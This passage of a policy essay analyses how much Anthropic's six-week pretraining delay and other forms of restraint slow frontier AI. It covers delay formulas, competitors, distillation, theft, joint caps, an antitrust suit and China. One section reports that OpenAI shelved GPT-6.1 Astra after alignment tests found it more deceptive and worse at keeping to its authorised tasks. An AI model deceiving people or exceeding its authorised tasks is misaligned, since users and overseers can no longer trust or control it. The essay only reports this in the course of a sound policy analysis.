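The two sets of results agree fairly well, but both come from the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Both also assume the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment.

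The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the promise is hardly worth commenting on. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of danger, which he considers optimistic. Six two-week waits would total 84 days. The modelled delays are shorter because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

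All these figures are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought the added time for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

### One company's share of the race

Whether the rest of the world waits as well depends on Anthropic's rivals. The delay formula used for fission assumes that a team withdraws for good. If a team with a share *s* of the field's chance of success halts completely for a time τ and then resumes, the expected delay is

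*s* / ((1 − *s*)Λ) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)Λτ))

Here Λ is the hazard rate of the whole field. The part before the multiplication sign is the delay from permanent withdrawal, and the part after it is the chance that a rival succeeds during the halt. If no rival has succeeded by the end of the halt, the team returns and avoids the rest of the delay. For a short halt the delay is close to *s* × τ, the team's share times the length of the halt.

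Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, so this calculation uses one year as the field's average wait. The last column shows the result if the company keeps working but loses 6% of its progress, since two and a half days is about 6% of six weeks.

| Company's share | Withdraws for good | Halts completely for six weeks | Loses 6% of its progress for six weeks |
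|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 weeks | 4 days | 6 hours |
| 25% | 4 months | 10 days | 14 hours |
| 50% | 1 year | 20 days | 1.2 days |
| 75% | 3 years | 31 days | 1.8 days |
| 90% | 9 years | 38 days | 2.1 days |

Nobody knows Anthropic's share. Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP in one afternoon would be surprising if that share were 90%, but they don't help much in choosing between 25% and 50%. At either 25% or 50%, the pretraining delay gives the world about one extra day.

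The formula's constant hazard rate ignores past work, but AI development is partly cumulative, like building a road. If the leader is at least six weeks ahead and stops for six weeks, the first arrival is delayed by six weeks. If it is only two weeks ahead, the delay is two weeks, because a rival then arrives first. A company in second place causes no delay by stopping.

A clear leader has the best case for holding back alone. Short lags between laboratories reduce the gain but don't eliminate it. If the leader is three months ahead, a six-week halt delays the next advance by the full six weeks, provided that the company really halts.

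### If followers depend on the leader

A leader that stops work on a capability delays it for longer if its followers learn from the leader. Suppose the leader is six months of work away from the capability, and a follower is three months behind the leader. If the follower needs no help, it will get there in nine months, so a leader that stops for good delays the capability by three months. If the follower instead slows to half speed once it has nothing left to copy, it will take three months to reach the point where the leader stopped and another twelve to finish. It will then arrive after fifteen months, a delay of nine months.

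A six-week halt is too short for this to matter, because the follower is still copying the leader's existing work when the halt ends.

It is uncertain how much the real followers depend on copying. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights, came close to the performance of American models in the summer of 2026 at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was then considering sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of distillation. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks that American companies have since made distillation harder and that Chinese ones are falling behind as a result. If this one reader's interpretation is right, a long American halt would slow China as well. DeepSeek's own work on reinforcement learning is evidence that Chinese progress would not stop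 entirely.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

Two months before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, 28 September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

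Anthropic postponed a model that did not yet exist, whereas OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 Astra and knew what was wrong with it. OpenAI's researchers could still use the model and what they learned in making it, so shelving the release may not have slowed their research at all. Customers waited perhaps a month for something better and could use competitors' models in the meantime.

Even so, the decision made a definite difference, because the public never got a model with those particular faults. The argument from replaceability fails here. A rival can supply roughly the same capabilities as GPT-6.1 Astra, but that doesn't put GPT-6.1 Astra's faults back into use. (The rival's model may have faults of its own, of course, and people who would have used OpenAI's may use that one.)

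### Safety, theft and copying

Anthropic could gain something similar from its delay if the next model turns out better aligned than it would have been. There is no evidence yet because pretraining has not begun, and nobody will be able to compare the model with the one Anthropic would have started in November.

In theory, a laboratory can improve safety without changing when its capabilities arrive. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. If it takes compute from customers to do more safety research early on, its capabilities arrive on the same dates. In the model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the initial risk assumed. Also cutting capability research lowers the probability by less than one further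 percentage point, even under the best rule tested.

These figures depend on assumptions about how much safety research accomplishes, which nobody has measured well. The model also covers only one laboratory, so it leaves out the danger from a rival that spends nothing extra on safety. But it does show why the number of days gained is an incomplete measure of restraint, since Anthropic's transfer of staff could matter even if it delays nothing.

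Theft could undo a laboratory's restraint altogether. A rival that steals the weights of a withheld model has the model anyway, much as Soviet physicists had the American bomb design. Anthropic says that protecting its weights better is a main reason for the delay, and Nolan reports that the company has tightened its internal security. That is a sensible reason to wait, because a company can't recover a stolen model by improving its security afterwards. There is no public measurement of how much harder Anthropic's weights are to steal than they were in October.

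Distillation, which means copying a model by training on its answers, is easier to prevent, since outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't query. The pause in general release should therefore do more against distillation than the pretraining delay does. The scale of the copying that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 suggests the effect could be large, but no one has published an estimate of how far a pause sets followers back. Companies can also still copy the models that were on sale before the pause.

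### Whether others follow

One company's delay would achieve much more if it led others to delay as well. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract staff and customers and their competitors imitate them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in this being true, though he is also in a good position to observe it.

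Access for outside evaluators is a better documented case. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, and asked governments to require the same of other companies. He notes that by the end of November a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. The order of events fits his theory, but doesn't show that Anthropic's commitment caused the recommendation.

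So far, there is no sign that Anthropic's pretraining delay has led anyone else to delay. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier, so that can't have been a response. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also proposed common limits on AI development before Anthropic's announcement. The two companies are at least answering each other. On 4 December, Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the kind of data that Pachocki had released and offering to work on shared measures.

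A company might also follow because it has promised to. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, Anthropic's policy is to plan to at least match competitors' safety measures if those are strong, unless it tries hard and can't. If several companies had policies like this, restraint by one could change what the others do, and the calculation that holds their behaviour fixed would be wrong.

Competitors will also notice what restraint costs. Investors didn't panic in this case, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, especially as Nolan reports that rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough were circulating that weekend.

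Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that leads in order to set an example also draws others into racing for more powerful AI. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. He also accepts that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively, so a slower Anthropic might keep much of its influence.

### If the rival is less careful

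Holding back may change who builds a technology first even when it doesn't change the date. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with rough numbers. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds the decisive AI and 60% if anyone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance is 70%. If it withdraws for good, the chance falls to 60%, unless the slower race makes the others safer, and they would have to become ten percentage points safer to offset the loss.

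With these numbers, that is a serious argument against withdrawing but a much weaker one against a short halt. If the field's average wait is a year, a company with a 50% chance of being first still has about a 47% chance after six weeks of halting completely, which Anthropic hasn't done. The halt lowers the overall probability that things go well from 70% to 69.4%, so it would be worthwhile if it made the company's own AI just over one percentage point safer.

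The numbers depend on how much safer the careful company is, which its rivals and critics dispute. The numbers are also based on the assumption that each company's level of safety is fixed. If Anthropic could be safer only by going more slowly, it would lose its safety advantage by refusing ever to slow down, and that advantage was supposed to justify staying ahead.

### All the laboratories at once

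Near-simultaneous advances are a good reason to expect little from one company's restraint, but not from joint restraint, because a rival can replace a company that stops only if the rival keeps going. With five equal laboratories and an average wait of a year for a result, one laboratory that halts for six weeks delays the result by about 8 days. If all five halt for those six weeks, the delay is 42 days. With ten laboratories, a single halt delays the result by only 4 days and a joint halt still delays it by 42, so the advantage of acting together grows as laboratories become easier to replace.

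Forecast delays from joint measures are much longer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, subject to an independent audit, and then limit the share that goes to making models more capable. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on such research. The paper estimates that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. That is over a hundred times the estimate for Anthropic's pretraining delay, but much of the difference comes from the cap's severity, and only part from the number of companies.

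elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap with a rule against using the newest models for research. The cap works at once, while the rule matters more as AI does a larger part of the work. A simpler option, from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on running models they already have.

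*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down together. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* advises policymakers to avoid putting the more cautious companies at a disadvantage, and rules that bind everyone would also help with that.

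### The antitrust suit

In the United States, companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict supply, though each may decide on its own to supply less. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

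If two laboratories slow down in the same month and are sued over it, a court has to decide whether they agreed to do so or each reacted separately to the same dangers. Many of the cases on Merton's list raise the same question of whether people acted independently. Similar conduct isn't enough to prove an agreement, just as similar inventions aren't enough to prove copying. But a company that wants to avoid such a suit has a reason not to hold the conversations that would make joint restraint work.

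Pachocki's proposal partly avoids the antitrust problem, because each laboratory would adopt the limits individually. A law imposing the same limits on everyone would avoid more of it, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

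### What to limit, and China

Companies also need a specific limit to agree on, and Pachocki suggested basing it partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A number is harder to argue about than a general promise to be careful. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, so a company could obey the limit and still make its models much more capable.

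A laboratory could also get around a limit on how well its models predict text in pre-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly but be just as dangerous. The three authors still think the limit would do some good alongside other measures. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) argues that a more basic obstacle is that nobody has settled what pacing AI would mean in practice, so its supporters and opponents are often arguing about different policies.

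An American agreement would still leave out China. In StanislavKrym's extract, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On that estimate, the United States could not slow down for the many years Lifland thinks necessary without losing its lead, unless China slowed down too. Lifland therefore proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

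Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that measuring the American lead in months understates it. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and compute becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research. A country with that advantage could slow down and speed up again later without losing its lead, as long as its export controls held and nobody stole the weights. That would allow a pause much longer than six weeks, but the advantage belongs to the whole country, and no single company can count on it while its American competitors keep going.
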